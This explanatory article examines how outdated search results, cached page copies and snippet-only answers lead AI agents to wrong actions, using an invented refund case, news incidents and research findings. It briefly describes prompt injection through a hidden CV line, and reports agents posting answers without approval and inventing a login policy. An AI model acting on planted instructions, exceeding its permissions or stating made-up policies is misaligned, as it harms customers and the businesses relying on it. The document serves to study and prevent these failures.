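# How outdated search results mislead AI agents, and how to prevent it

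## How an outdated page becomes an action

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in several steps and can change things outside the conversation, such as by updating a customer's record or paying out money. Many agents search the web or a company's own documents before they answer or act. In this step, called retrieval, software fetches documents or search results and places them in the model's input. Retrieval is the usual way to give a model information newer than its training data. It works only if the documents are still accurate, and many are not. Prices, refund rules, medical advice and software interfaces change, while the pages that describe them mostly stay online.

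A stale document was correct when it was written but no longer applies when the question is asked. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) gives an example from American law. For four decades, courts deferred to federal agencies under the Chevron doctrine, which the Supreme Court ended in 2024. An agent that relies today on a careful summary of Chevron from 2020 will be wrong. Because staleness depends on the date of the question, it cannot be detected from the document's text alone. The model's own knowledge is not a reliable safeguard either, since Ahmed and colleagues found that a single stale document can cause a model to wrongly answer a question it gets right without that document.

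Software now does much of the reading on the web. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the network company Cloudflare showing that page fetches prompted by questions to AI assistants grew more than 15-fold over 2025.

### From a message to a tool call

The word "agent" has many definitions. *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 Anthropic article by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, code fixes the order of the steps in advance, while in an agent the model chooses the steps and tools as it goes. The programmer of a workflow has therefore already decided which source the system consults about refunds, but an agent's model chooses what to search for, which page to use and when to stop looking. The article names customer support as one of two especially promising uses for agents, partly because software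 can issue refunds.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. Ordinary software, rather than the model, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or stops for some other reason. A request to look up an order has the same form as a request to pay out money, so the loop has no pause before a payment unless someone builds one in. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) use the term "consequential actions" for tool calls that change an application's state or have outside effects, and argue that an agent should establish the relevant facts before making one.

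Web search is another tool in this loop. The model writes a query, and the tool returns a ranked list of results. Each result typically has an address, a title and a snippet, which is a short extract the model can read without opening the page. Results in Anthropic's *Web search tool* also have a field for the date the site was last updated. In OpenAI's *Web search*, a reasoning model can then open a page from the list or search for a phrase within it. A model may open one or more pages, or answer from the snippets alone.

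An old page can reach the top of such a list because search systems score texts largely by how well they match the query, and an outdated text can match as well as a current one. *StaleBench* (2026) measured this effect in the memory that agents keep of earlier conversations. Such a memory might hold one sentence that places the cyclist Peter Sagan in the team Bora-Hansgrohe and a later one that places him in TotalEnergies. Both fit a question about his current team. Across the benchmark's real facts, the system retrieved the outdated version 53% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Web search engines also weigh signals other than similarity, so the percentage does not carry over to them, but they face the same difficulty because an old page about a shop's refunds and a new one use nearly the same words.

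### A refund on day 45

The shop, customer and web pages in the following example are invented. The example is simple so that readers can follow a single wrong fact from a search result to a payment.

An online shop runs a support agent with four tools: `web_search`, `open_page`, `get_order` and `issue_refund`. The first three fetch information, and only `issue_refund` takes a consequential action. In December 2026, a customer asks for a $180 refund 45 days after the purchase. Three web pages are relevant to the request.

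| Page | Date | Refund window | Return of the goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | March 2022 | 60 days | Not needed |
| Official policy | In force since 1 June 2026 | 30 days | Required |
| Blog post | November 2026 | 60 days | Not needed |

The forum post was right in 2022, but the shop later changed its rule and nobody corrected the thread. The blogger repeated the old rule without checking the policy page. The refund then goes wrong as follows.

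1. The agent calls `get_order`. The order system returns a price of $180 and a purchase date 45 days back, and both are correct.
2. The agent still lacks the refund rule. None of its tools reads the policy directly, so the model sends `web_search` a query with the shop's name and the words "refund how many days".
3. The tool returns a ranked list with the forum post in first place. Its snippet contains the phrase "60 days, no return needed". The official policy and the blog post stand further down.
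4. The model calls `open_page` on the forum post, and the full text agrees with the snippet. The date of the post may sit in small type beside the author's name, or may have dropped out when the tool converted the page to plain text.
5. The blog post's snippet gives the same 60 days under a date of last month. Two sources now appear to agree, although both go back to the same dead rule.
6. The model compares 45 with 60 and emits a call to `issue_refund` for $180.
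7. The shop's software runs the call, the money moves, and the agent writes to the customer that there is no need to send anything back.

Under the current policy, the customer was 15 days too late. Even on day 20, the shop would have required the customer to return the item. It has lost both the $180 and the item, yet someone skimming the log would see little cause for alarm, because the order data and arithmetic were correct and the payment went through without an error. Opening the official policy as well might not have prevented the loss. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) found that a model can follow an obsolete statement even when it has both versions.

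A sensible company wouldn't let its agent learn the company's own rules from the open web, and a direct connection to the current policy would prevent this refund. But a search of the company's internal documents can fail in the same way, because companies' document stores are full of superseded handbooks and old wiki pages.

### Stale, false, planted, remembered and invented

Several other faults could have produced the same wrong refund. They need different remedies, so it is worth keeping them apart.

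Some claims are already false when they are published. Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, reports that a toilet paper company, Who Gives A Crap, emailed a subscriber a new price of $69.50 for 24 rolls. This was a typo for 48 rolls, but when the customer queried the increase, the company's AI agent confirmed it. Checking the email's age would not have caught the error. The blog post in the refund case has the same problem. The 60-day rule had once been real, but the claim that it applied in November 2026 was false on the day the blogger published it. Of the two bad pages in that case, the blog post is harder to catch because its date gives no sign of the error.

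OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines prompt injection as instructions placed in outside content to make a model do something the user did not ask for. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it for interview. One defence is to teach the model not to obey such lines. Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave asks them to treat instructions inside search results as information, not as commands. Neither this defence nor a filter for hostile text would catch the forum post, because it contains no instructions and was written only to help other shoppers.

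Outdated facts can also come from a model's training data. The University of Sydney's *Woolworths AI agent rambled about its mother* (2026) offers this as an explanation for pricing errors by an Australian supermarket's assistant: a language model works from learned patterns and has no access to current prices unless somebody connects it to a live database. A model whose training data included the shop's old terms might similarly answer "60 days" without searching. Retrieval corrects this kind of error, but it caused the error in the refund case. An auditor can often tell whether an error came from training or retrieval by asking the model the same question with the search tool switched off.

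Finally, a model may make up a policy. In April 2025, users of the coding tool Cursor were logged out when they switched devices, and a support bot that signed as "Sam" told them by email that this was expected behaviour under a new login policy. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that no such policy existed. The record of what the agent retrieved is the best evidence for distinguishing this from a stale-document failure. After a stale-document failure, the record contains a page with the wrong rule. If it contains no such page, the rule came from the model, and it remains to check whether the rule ever existed.

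### Outdated and unreliable

An old forum post can have two separate faults, which people tend to lump together by calling it "a bad source". This post is outdated because the rule it describes ended on 1 June 2026, and unreliable because its author had no authority to state the shop's rules. Even in March 2022, an agent that paid out money on a stranger's word would have been right only by luck.

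A source's authority is its standing to settle a given question, and the shop's own policy page has that authority on the shop's refunds. An authoritative source can still become outdated. If the shop had left a copy of its 2022 policy on its website, that copy would once have had full authority but would now be as outdated as the forum post. The blog post has a recent date but no authority. An agent that sorts its results by date will rank the blog post above the forum post and pay the same refund. An agent that trusts anything on the shop's own site will reject both posts but accept the old copy. Anthropic's guidance for Claude sensibly asks for scepticism towards unreliable websites, but this helps only with sources that lack authority, not with outdated ones.

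### Why an action is worse than a wrong answer

When an agent only answers a question, a person can still catch an error before acting on it. A shop employee who reads "60 days" in the answer can check the policy page before paying a refund. In its support page *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses*, Anthropic tells users to review the sources Claude cites, because the original may contain context that the answer leaves out. If the agent calls `issue_refund` itself, the call goes ahead without that review.

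Few people check the sources even when they can. Chen and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary only 1% of the time. Those who do check may still miss the problem, because a citation from Anthropic's search tool quotes at most 150 characters of the page. That is enough to include the 60-day rule but may well leave out the year of the post. OpenAI notes that a model often consults more pages than it cites, so the page that most influenced the decision may not be cited.

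Wrong answers can cost money too. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days after his flight. But Air Canada refused the claim and contested it before paying. In the refund case, the money is gone before the shop discovers the mistake, and the shop may never discover it.

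To get the money back, the shop would have to charge a customer whom it has told in writing to keep both the goods and the refund. Later steps also build on the refund. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a refund returns an identification number, which the agent then uses in a notice to the customer. Anyone reversing the refund has to correct every record that followed from it, and cannot unsend the notice.

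An agent can also repeat the error, because it can run much the same search for every customer with the same question and get much the same results. An employee who misreads a forum thread makes one mistake, which a colleague may notice. If 100 customers a month ask for $180 between day 31 and day 60, the shop loses $18,000 a month in payments that all look normal.

Agents that keep a history of their own work may be even more likely to act on outdated information. *Experience Rot* (2026) studied agents whose software tools had changed since they last used them. Agents with no history searched the documentation in every run where only the documentation listed the required fields, and in 70% of runs where the meaning of a number had changed. Agents with a record of earlier calls searched it in at most 6% of runs, and mostly copied what had worked before. In one run, a model noted that the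 current definition no longer listed a field, but used it anyway because the tool had accepted it before. The experiments tested software interfaces, not refund rules, but an agent that remembers approving a refund on day 45 could keep applying the 60-day rule long after the forum post has dropped out of the search results.

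## Recognising the failure in reported incidents

Outsiders rarely see the record of what an agent retrieved. They usually have only a news article, a company's statement or occasionally a legal ruling, and different faults look much the same in these sources. The five questions below help to tell the faults apart, and each is answered for the refund on day 45.

1. Which source did the agent use? It used the forum post of March 2022.
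2. Was the claim ever true? Yes, until the shop dropped its 60-day rule.
3. Who maintained the source? Nobody did. The author had no duty to correct the post, and the shop did not control it.
4. Did the agent act, or did a person act on its advice? The agent paid the refund itself.
5. Which check was missing? Nothing made the agent read the policy in force before it paid.

A claim can be outdated only if it was once true. If nobody knows whether the claim in an incident was ever true, the incident remains unclassified, even if it resembles known cases of outdated information.

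### Amazon's outdated wiki

In March 2026, Amazon said an AI tool had given bad advice drawn from an outdated internal document. It said this while disputing press reports about a series of outages, and some later accounts have merged the two stories.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that four high-severity incidents hit Amazon's retail website in one week. One, on 5 March, lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts. Amazon reportedly lost 120,000 orders in an outage on 2 March and another 6.3 million in the one on 5 March, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*.

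The following Tuesday, Amazon's retail technology staff discussed the outages at their weekly meeting. According to the Financial Times, a briefing note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that one fault could damage a large part of the system. The note linked the trend to "Gen-AI assisted changes", among other factors. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon calls engineers to address issues caused by use of AI tools* also quotes the note as saying that safeguards for generative AI tools were "not yet fully established". Roytburg adds that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, and that the Financial Times had seen both versions.

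Amazon replied on its website that the outages were unrelated and that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". None of the incidents involved AI-written code. Amazon called the cause a user error, "unrelated to AI", and said that its systems had let the error have a broader impact than it should have. It said it had since addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance.

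Amazon did not say which incident involved the old wiki. According to Tom's Hardware, it attributed the six-hour outage to a faulty code deployment, and its statement does not connect that deployment with the wiki. Roytburg's headline attributes the retail website's crash to advice that an agent took from an old wiki, but the article's only evidence is Amazon's own sentence, which doesn't identify an outage. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* also presents lost orders as the result. Until better evidence appears, the millions of lost orders do not belong in an estimate of the harm a stale document can cause.

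The accounts also conflict over what Amazon did next. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, describes a reported internal email that would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies having this requirement, but Wharton reports the new reviews as fact. Canadian Occupational Safety describes a 90-day programme of stricter review for critical code changes on about 335 systems. Amazon's denial and the reports of stricter review could both be true if the review applies whether or not a change was made with AI.

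Amazon's claim that the cause was unrelated to AI is hard to reconcile with the rest of its statement. The engineer went wrong by following the tool's advice, and the tool based that advice on a page that somebody should have updated or removed, so "user error" describes only the last step. Amazon could fairly answer that an engineer might have misread the same wiki without the tool, and that a well-built system would have limited the damage either way. But Amazon also has an interest in protecting the reputation of its AI tools. Over an earlier incident, the newsletter Last Week in AWS had accused it of sacrificing its engineers' reputations to avoid admitting that such a tool might have played a part.

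The word "inferred" leaves it unclear what the wiki page said. The page may have contained an old instruction that the tool passed on, which would make this a stale-document failure. Or the tool may have drawn a conclusion that the page never supported, even when it was current. Updating the wiki would fix the first fault but perhaps not the second. Wharton calls the episode a "wiki hallucination", which does not distinguish between the two.

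### Bad advice from other sources

About a week later, reporters described an incident at Meta that closely resembled Amazon's. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that an engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question from the company's forum. The agent also posted its answer on the forum, without approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours staff could access company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson said nobody had mishandled user data and the agent had done nothing beyond posting an answer.

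As at Amazon, a person could have caught the error before it did damage but did not. Meta's spokesperson said that further checks by that employee would have prevented it. Neither The Verge nor The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports where the advice came from. The agent may have read an old page, misread a current one or used no document, so the case's similarity to Amazon's, which happened in the same month, is not enough to blame stale documents. The reports do establish that the agent published an answer without permission, which fresher documents would not have prevented.

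In the 2025 Cursor case, the support bot cited a login policy that had never existed. According to Goldman, co-founder Michael Truell acknowledged that the bot had given an incorrect answer and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out. Some users reported cancelling their subscriptions in the meantime. Putting dates on the company's documents would not have helped, because no document contained the policy. It might have helped to let the bot state a policy only if it could point to the page containing it.

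An old source isn't always outdated. In May 2024, soon after Google began placing AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above its search results, one of them recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. Users traced the advice to a Reddit joke from about eleven years earlier. The joke's age didn't cause the error, since the advice was already wrong when it was posted.

A BBC journalist has since shown that a new page can do the same. Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections* reports that the journalist spent about 20 minutes on a made-up blog post that called its author the world's best hot-dog-eating technology reporter. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews were repeating parts of it, though Claude was not. A freshness check, which tests how old a document is, would have passed the post.

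Google's AI summaries now seem to update quickly once somebody publishes a correction. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that before the November 2026 midterm elections, an AI Overview repeated an unfounded allegation against a Senate candidate. When AFP tried again after fact-checkers had widely debunked the story, the AI tools cited the fact-checkers. Google said its systems had quickly updated to show the latest reporting. However, the choice of sources remains a weakness across the industry. The article cites a study by Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, which found that chatbots still frequently cited poor sources such as Reddit threads.

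### Wrong or outdated answers about voting

Searches for voting rules are likely to return outdated pages, because deadlines change with every election while old pages stay online. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on a test of seven AI chatbots and search tools, conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 13.9% of the answers about how, when and where to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Errors in 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or skipping a required step.

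The results depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting in a third of its answers, Copilot in a quarter and ChatGPT in a tenth. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's main safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through the developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared this interface with the ordinary website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions and was still testing them.

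The 13.9% figure counts wrong and outdated answers together. Stale documents could account for anywhere from none of it to all of it, so it can't be used as a rate of staleness. The test does show that chatbots often make mistakes about the kind of facts that go out of date.

A reader can sometimes tell whether outdated information caused a wrong date by comparing it with the dates of earlier elections. In one example that NPR saw, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan that were later than the real ones. If they matched the deadlines of a previous election, the likely cause would be an old page or old training data, but NPR does not give the dates. AFP reports that Gemini named 3 November as the last day to request a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the real deadline. Since 3 November was election day in 2026, the model probably confused two dates from the current calendar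 rather than using a page from an earlier election.

*Intelligence Gaps*, by the American nonprofit States United, comes closer to measuring staleness. It found that AI platforms were slow to pick up rapidly changing information about candidates and did not consistently direct voters to their state's official election website. Sending voters there would correct many errors, although official pages can also be out of date.

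### Legal responsibility

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected the kind of argument a company might use to blame its agent's mistake on the software's supplier, an old web page or the customer who believed the agent.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could still apply within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. The answer linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, applied within the 90 days and got no refund. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

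Air Canada argued to the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and found the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. It did not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another, and Rivers found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

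Nobody established why the chatbot was wrong. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal did not determine whether the 90-day rule had ever existed. Goldman reports that a security executive described the rule as a policy that did not exist, but the published facts are equally consistent with a rule that the airline once had and later dropped.

Liability did not depend on the answer. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that reasonable reliance on the statement caused a loss. An outdated statement can meet all of these conditions. A company might even find it harder to show that it took reasonable care when its statement is outdated, since it changed the rule itself and knew the date. Having the correct 30-day policy elsewhere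 on its website would probably not help the shop in the refund case much. However, the decision has limited force as a precedent because it does not come from a court, as Business Law Today notes.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority takes a similar position on AI agents in general. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that a business is responsible for what an agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate its customers.

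The regulator gives an agent that handles refunds as one example. It advises businesses to have an experienced person regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers, and in particular check whether its decisions reflect differences in time limits and amounts. If the agent sometimes overlooks an extended returns policy, the business should correct it quickly.

That example reverses the refund case, in which the forum post was more generous than the current policy and the shop bore the loss. If the post had given 14 days and the current policy 30, the agent would have refused a customer on day 20 who was entitled to a refund, and the shop would have broken its own terms. The shop would also have been less likely to find out, because a refused customer may give up, whereas an unjustified refund leaves an entry in the accounts.

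The guidance explains existing consumer law for businesses that deal with customers through their own agents. In *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, Downes points out that responsibility is less clear when a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini misrepresents a product. If such an assistant relied on the forum post and told a shopper that the shop still gave 60 days, the shop would have said nothing wrong, and the shopper might have no one obvious to complain to.

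### What incident reports cannot show

Applied to the six cases, the five questions leave many gaps.

| Case | Source used | Ever true? | Who maintained it | Who acted | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon wiki, 2026 | Internal wiki | Probably | Amazon; owner not named | Engineer | Comparing the advice with current practice |
| Meta agent, 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Employee | Testing the advice before using it |
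| Cursor bot, 2025 | Apparently none | No | Nobody | Customers | Finding the policy before citing it |
| AI Overviews, 2024 | Joke on Reddit | No | Nobody | No action reported | Judging whether the source was serious |
| Voting answers, 2026 | Not reported | Unknown | Not reported | No action reported | Comparing dates with the state's election site |
| Air Canada, 2022 | Not disclosed | Unknown | Air Canada ran the chatbot | Passenger | Comparing the chatbot with the policy page |

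Only the Amazon case is known to involve an outdated source, and the evidence for that is one sentence from the company. Stale documents may have caused the Meta and Air Canada errors and some of the wrong voting answers, but the published facts do not establish this. In none of the six cases did an agent read an outdated page and then move money or change a record by itself. Researchers and companies have documented the steps in the refund on day 45 separately, but no public incident yet confirms the whole sequence.

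The sequence may still be common, because reporters cover lost orders and exposed user data but not a mistaken $180 refund. A company that notices such a refund has little reason to publicise it. Amazon mentioned its wiki to rebut a newspaper, and might otherwise have discussed the matter only in a weekly meeting. Published cases can also overstate the problem, because a company that would rather not blame its AI tool can blame an old wiki instead.

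Even a complete list of incidents would not show how often relying on retrieved documents leads to one. Calculating that rate also requires the total number of times agents relied on retrieved documents, including the times when the documents were current or the error did no harm. A rise in reported cases could mean that agents were failing more often, that more companies were using agents, or that journalists had become more interested in such failures.

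Systematic tests do have a known number of questions, but their results depend heavily on what the testers ask and how they mark the answers. Before the same midterm elections, Forum AI found at least one factual error in almost 40% of chatbots' answers, while the test that NPR reported found a clear factual error in 5.1%. Neither figure separates outdated answers from other errors. A shop that wants to know how often its agent pays under a rule that no longer applies would do better to take a random sample of the agent's decisions, including refusals and payments that nobody complained about, and compare each with the policy in force that day.

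## Checking what the search tool hands to the agent

Comparing an agent's refunds with the policy in force shows how often the agent goes wrong, but not why. For that, an auditor has to know what text the search tool delivered and how old it was. The vendors' descriptions are little help. Anthropic says its search tool gives the model direct access to real-time web content, and OpenAI describes its own as a way to reach up-to-date information. Both tools search the live web, but old text can still reach the agent through the search index, the snippet or a stored copy of the page.

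A search index is a search engine's record of the web, which the engine builds before anyone searches. If a page has changed since the engine last visited it, the index still holds the earlier version. Company document search works in much the same way. The software usually splits documents into passages and stores them, and Chen and colleagues point out that it may answer from a stored passage without requesting the original page. If an employee corrects a handbook, the agent may keep finding the old text until the software indexes the handbook again.

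Search engines typically take snippets from their indexed copy of a page, so a snippet can be as old as that copy. Even when the page is current, a snippet can mislead by showing the sentence that describes an old rule and leaving out the next one, which says the rule has ended.

When the agent opens a page, the tool may save time and money by supplying a copy it stored for an earlier question instead of contacting the website again. Suppose the shop in the refund case replaced "60 days" with "30 days" on its policy page at midnight on 1 June 2026. An agent that opened the official page that morning could still have received the 60-day text, and would have had good reason to trust it because it came from the shop's own address. By December, such a copy would almost certainly be gone. But the forum post would still be wrong even if the tool had just fetched it.

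### How long services keep a copy

Chen and colleagues measured the age of stored copies from outside the AI services. They ran two web servers and placed unguessable codes in the text of each test page. They gave an AI service the page's address and asked it to quote one of the codes. No model could know the code from training, so a correct answer proved that the page's text had reached the model. They checked the server's log to see whether the service had requested the page for that question. Later, they asked for a different code on the same page, so the service could not simply repeat its earlier answer. If the new answer was correct and the log contained no new request, the service had used a stored copy.

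The tests began between 15 September and 10 November 2026, usually with at least three runs of each. They covered OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 and xAI's grok-4.3. Google's gemini-3.1-flash-lite was tested only on public pages, because its tool gave no usable answers about the researchers' own pages. None of these is its vendor's strongest model, but the stored copies of pages seem to belong to the search service rather than the model. In every completed trial at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, a page fetched for one model was reused for another model from the same vendor. Pages were also reused for other customers, so the age of the text an agent reads can depend on when another customer last asked about the page.

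To measure how long an old version of a page stays in use, the researchers changed a page without changing its address and asked about it again. OpenAI's service began giving some updated answers after about 30 minutes. Anthropic's and xAI's services gave outdated answers for a day or more. Repeated questions about a page did not make OpenAI or xAI keep its old copy longer, so popular pages did not stay outdated longer, at least on those two services.

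The services might treat new test pages on unknown websites unusually, so the researchers also asked about eight public counters whose values only rise, such as the number of the latest block in the Ethereum blockchain. They asked each service every 45 minutes for about three days and compared the answers with their own log of the true values. Google's answers were almost current, OpenAI's were typically about an hour old, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven.

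| Service | Typical lag on public counters | First updated answers on a changed test page | After a failed page was repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Almost none | Not tested | Not tested |
| OpenAI | About 1 hour | After about 30 minutes | No new request for about 25 minutes, then often still the old error |
| xAI | About 8 hours | After a day or more | Prompt recovery, except after a "not found" error |
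| Anthropic | About 11 hours | After a day or more | No new request in up to about 11 hours |

Some lags were much longer than these typical ones. One of the counters was a public randomness service run by NIST, the American standards institute, which publishes a new value every minute. In most rounds, Anthropic's service answered from a copy retrieved on 24 October, more than ten days earlier. Google's answers were within minutes of the true value after a successful fetch but more than a day behind after a failed one, because the model then gave an old value instead of none. An agent's software should therefore treat a failed fetch as a missing answer, whatever the model writes afterward.

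Ordinary web pages are harder to test than counters. On 90 homepages that change often, Anthropic's copy was over an hour old in 65% of answers and over a week old in 7%. The researchers could measure this only because Anthropic reports when it fetched each page. With the other services, they could not reliably tell an outdated answer from a misquotation.

A search tool can fetch the current version of a page and still give an outdated answer. After OpenAI's service had fetched the changed version of a test page, about 60% of its answers still quoted the old one. These answers used about a third fewer input tokens (the units of text a model reads), as if the model had never seen the new page. Chen and colleagues guess that the tool answers from a copy it already holds and uses the fetch only to refresh that copy for the next question, but they cannot see inside the tool to check. Whatever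 the reason, a shop that finds the request in its server log cannot conclude that the customer got the current rule.

Websites can limit the reuse of copies by sending a standard header called Cache-Control with each page, which states whether a copy may be kept and how long it may be reused. The researchers tried 19 settings of this header, and none made any difference at OpenAI or xAI. They made no difference at Anthropic either until mid-October, but from 17 October its service fetched a fresh copy for every question if the page was marked "no-store", which forbids keeping any copy. The improvement was less consistent on public websites, where only 42% of the answers about "no-store" pages complied with the mark. A shop loses little by marking its policy page "no-store", but it should not rely on AI services to follow the instruction.

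Services also cache failures. In one set of tests, a page returned an error for the first question and worked normally afterwards. Anthropic's service never requested the page again during the test, which ran for up to about 11 hours, and kept reporting it as broken. OpenAI's requested it again after about 25 minutes, but in 70% of those trials the answer still described the old error. If the shop's policy page fails for two minutes during maintenance, an agent may be unable to read it for the rest of the working day and may rely on the forum post instead.

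Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* (2026) describes a similar problem outside the laboratory. A developer asked Claude about a new kind of table for Slack messages. Claude said the limit was 101 rows, but Slack's official page gave 201. Claude linked to the correct page but repeated the old figure each time the developer switched models. The developer suspects that Claude was reading a stored copy of the page. That fits the finding that models from one vendor share copies, but the article gives no retrieval time, so the cause is unconfirmed.

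### Text that never reaches the model

Before a model reads a page, the tool converts it to plain text, which can remove parts of the page. Dates are especially at risk because many websites record a page's publication and modification dates in JSON-LD, a block of machine-readable data that search engines use but browsers never display. Chen and colleagues hid some of their codes in such a block and others in text that a browser adds by running a script. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's services returned none of these codes, though all three found the codes in ordinary text.

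The researchers hid codes, but a date in the same place would be lost too. About 40% of the popular homepages they checked contained JSON-LD. A shop that wants agents to see "in force since 1 June 2026" has to put it in the page's visible text, without relying on a script. Otherwise the model may receive the 30-day rule without its start date, and have no reason to prefer it to a forum post that says 60 days.

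A search tool can also lose a whole document or the end of a long one. OpenAI's service downloaded test files in Markdown, XML, CSV and Word format and then rejected them as unsupported. It rejected at least the first three because of the label the server attached, since it accepted identical text labelled as an ordinary web page. xAI's service read only the first half megabyte of a long page, without notifying the user. If a company adds amendments at the end of a very long set of terms, such a service may read the original rule and miss its replacement.

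### Answering from the snippet alone

A current page doesn't help if the model never opens it. In a test dated 8 August 2026, a model had to judge whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. It searched PayPal's website, received 18 results and opened none. It then wrongly confirmed that he was, citing paypal.com, although Enrique Lores had held the job since 1 March.

The example comes from *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026), which assembled 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff that developers reported for the tested models. The models were therefore unlikely to have learned the new values in training and usually had to search for them. The facts include athletes' clubs, companies' revenues, drug labels and people's deaths. Each has an outdated value and a current one, so a grader can tell an outdated answer from one that is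 wrong in some other way.

The researchers first tested GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, with OpenAI's own web search. In 53.6% of cases it answered without opening a page, although each search returned 23 results on average. For each fact, they then gave Luna and six configurations of freely downloadable models the same saved list of ten search results. This "frozen" list always included a page with the right answer, which the models could open. The share of answers given without opening a page ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for qwen3-8b.

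Luna's own share fell from 53.6% to 9.9% when the researchers replaced OpenAI's search with the frozen list. How often a model opens pages evidently depends on the search tool as well as the model, so a builder has to measure it in the agent's setup rather than rely on a published figure.

Across the frozen tests, answers based on snippets alone were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. The gap was widest in sports, where the freely downloadable models gave outdated answers in 20.2% of cases without an opened page and in 2.1% with one. The search results help explain this, because they often contained both the player's old club and the new one. At least one snippet named the old club for 70% of the transfers, and at least one named the new club for 72%. For changes to drug labels, by contrast, only 8% of the result lists contained the new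 wording in any snippet. A refund period probably resembles the sports case, since a number of days fits easily into a snippet.

The 6.4% and 1.3% figures alone don't prove that opening pages prevents errors, because part of the gap may be a difference between models. The models chose when to open a page, and the weakest, qwen3-8b, opened the fewest. Luna even answered simple questions slightly more accurately with OpenAI's search (93.5%), where it mostly relied on snippets, than with the frozen list (91.8%), where it mostly opened pages, though the two searches returned different results.

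Better evidence comes from an experiment that tested models on 50 outdated claims, each naming an athlete's former club. When gemma-4-31b had to find the Wikipedia page itself, it endorsed 14 of the 50 claims, in every case without opening a page. When the researchers put the same page in the prompt, it endorsed none. With the same change, gpt-oss-20b went from endorsing 11 of 47 claims to 1 of 50. The smaller qwen3-8b improved only from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49, so having the right page in the prompt was not always enough.

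Walters and colleagues looked inside three of the models during such failures. A language model computes its answer in a series of layers, and a technique called the logit lens estimates which words rank highest at each layer. The prompt named the player's old club as the current one but also contained the current Wikipedia page. When qwen3-8b and gpt-oss-20b failed, the new club ranked ahead for several of the upper layers before the old one overtook it in the last few. In gemma-4-31b, the old club rose first and stayed ahead. The page raised the new club's score in all three models but did not lower the old club's score enough. The researchers did not alter the layers to see whether the answer changed, so these results do not prove what caused the failures.

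An agent normally reads the question before the pages, so the question may be far back in its input by the time it answers. In a test where the model had to find the one outdated line in a list of facts, repeating the whole question after each opened page corrected 41 of 157 failed checks (26%).

The study included only one commercial model, the lightest of its generation, and larger ones may open pages more readily. Most prompts also required the model to end with a fixed line, where it could say it was unable to verify the claim. In a separate check without search, adding such a line lowered Luna's endorsement of false claims by 17.5 percentage points. Ordinary conversations have no such line, so failure rates there may be higher.

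### What the dates in search results mean

Search tools return few dates, and the dates they do return mean different things. The entries for Google and xAI below come from the tests by Chen and colleagues, and the others come from the vendors' documentation.

| Tool | Date or time returned | What it records |
|---|---|---|
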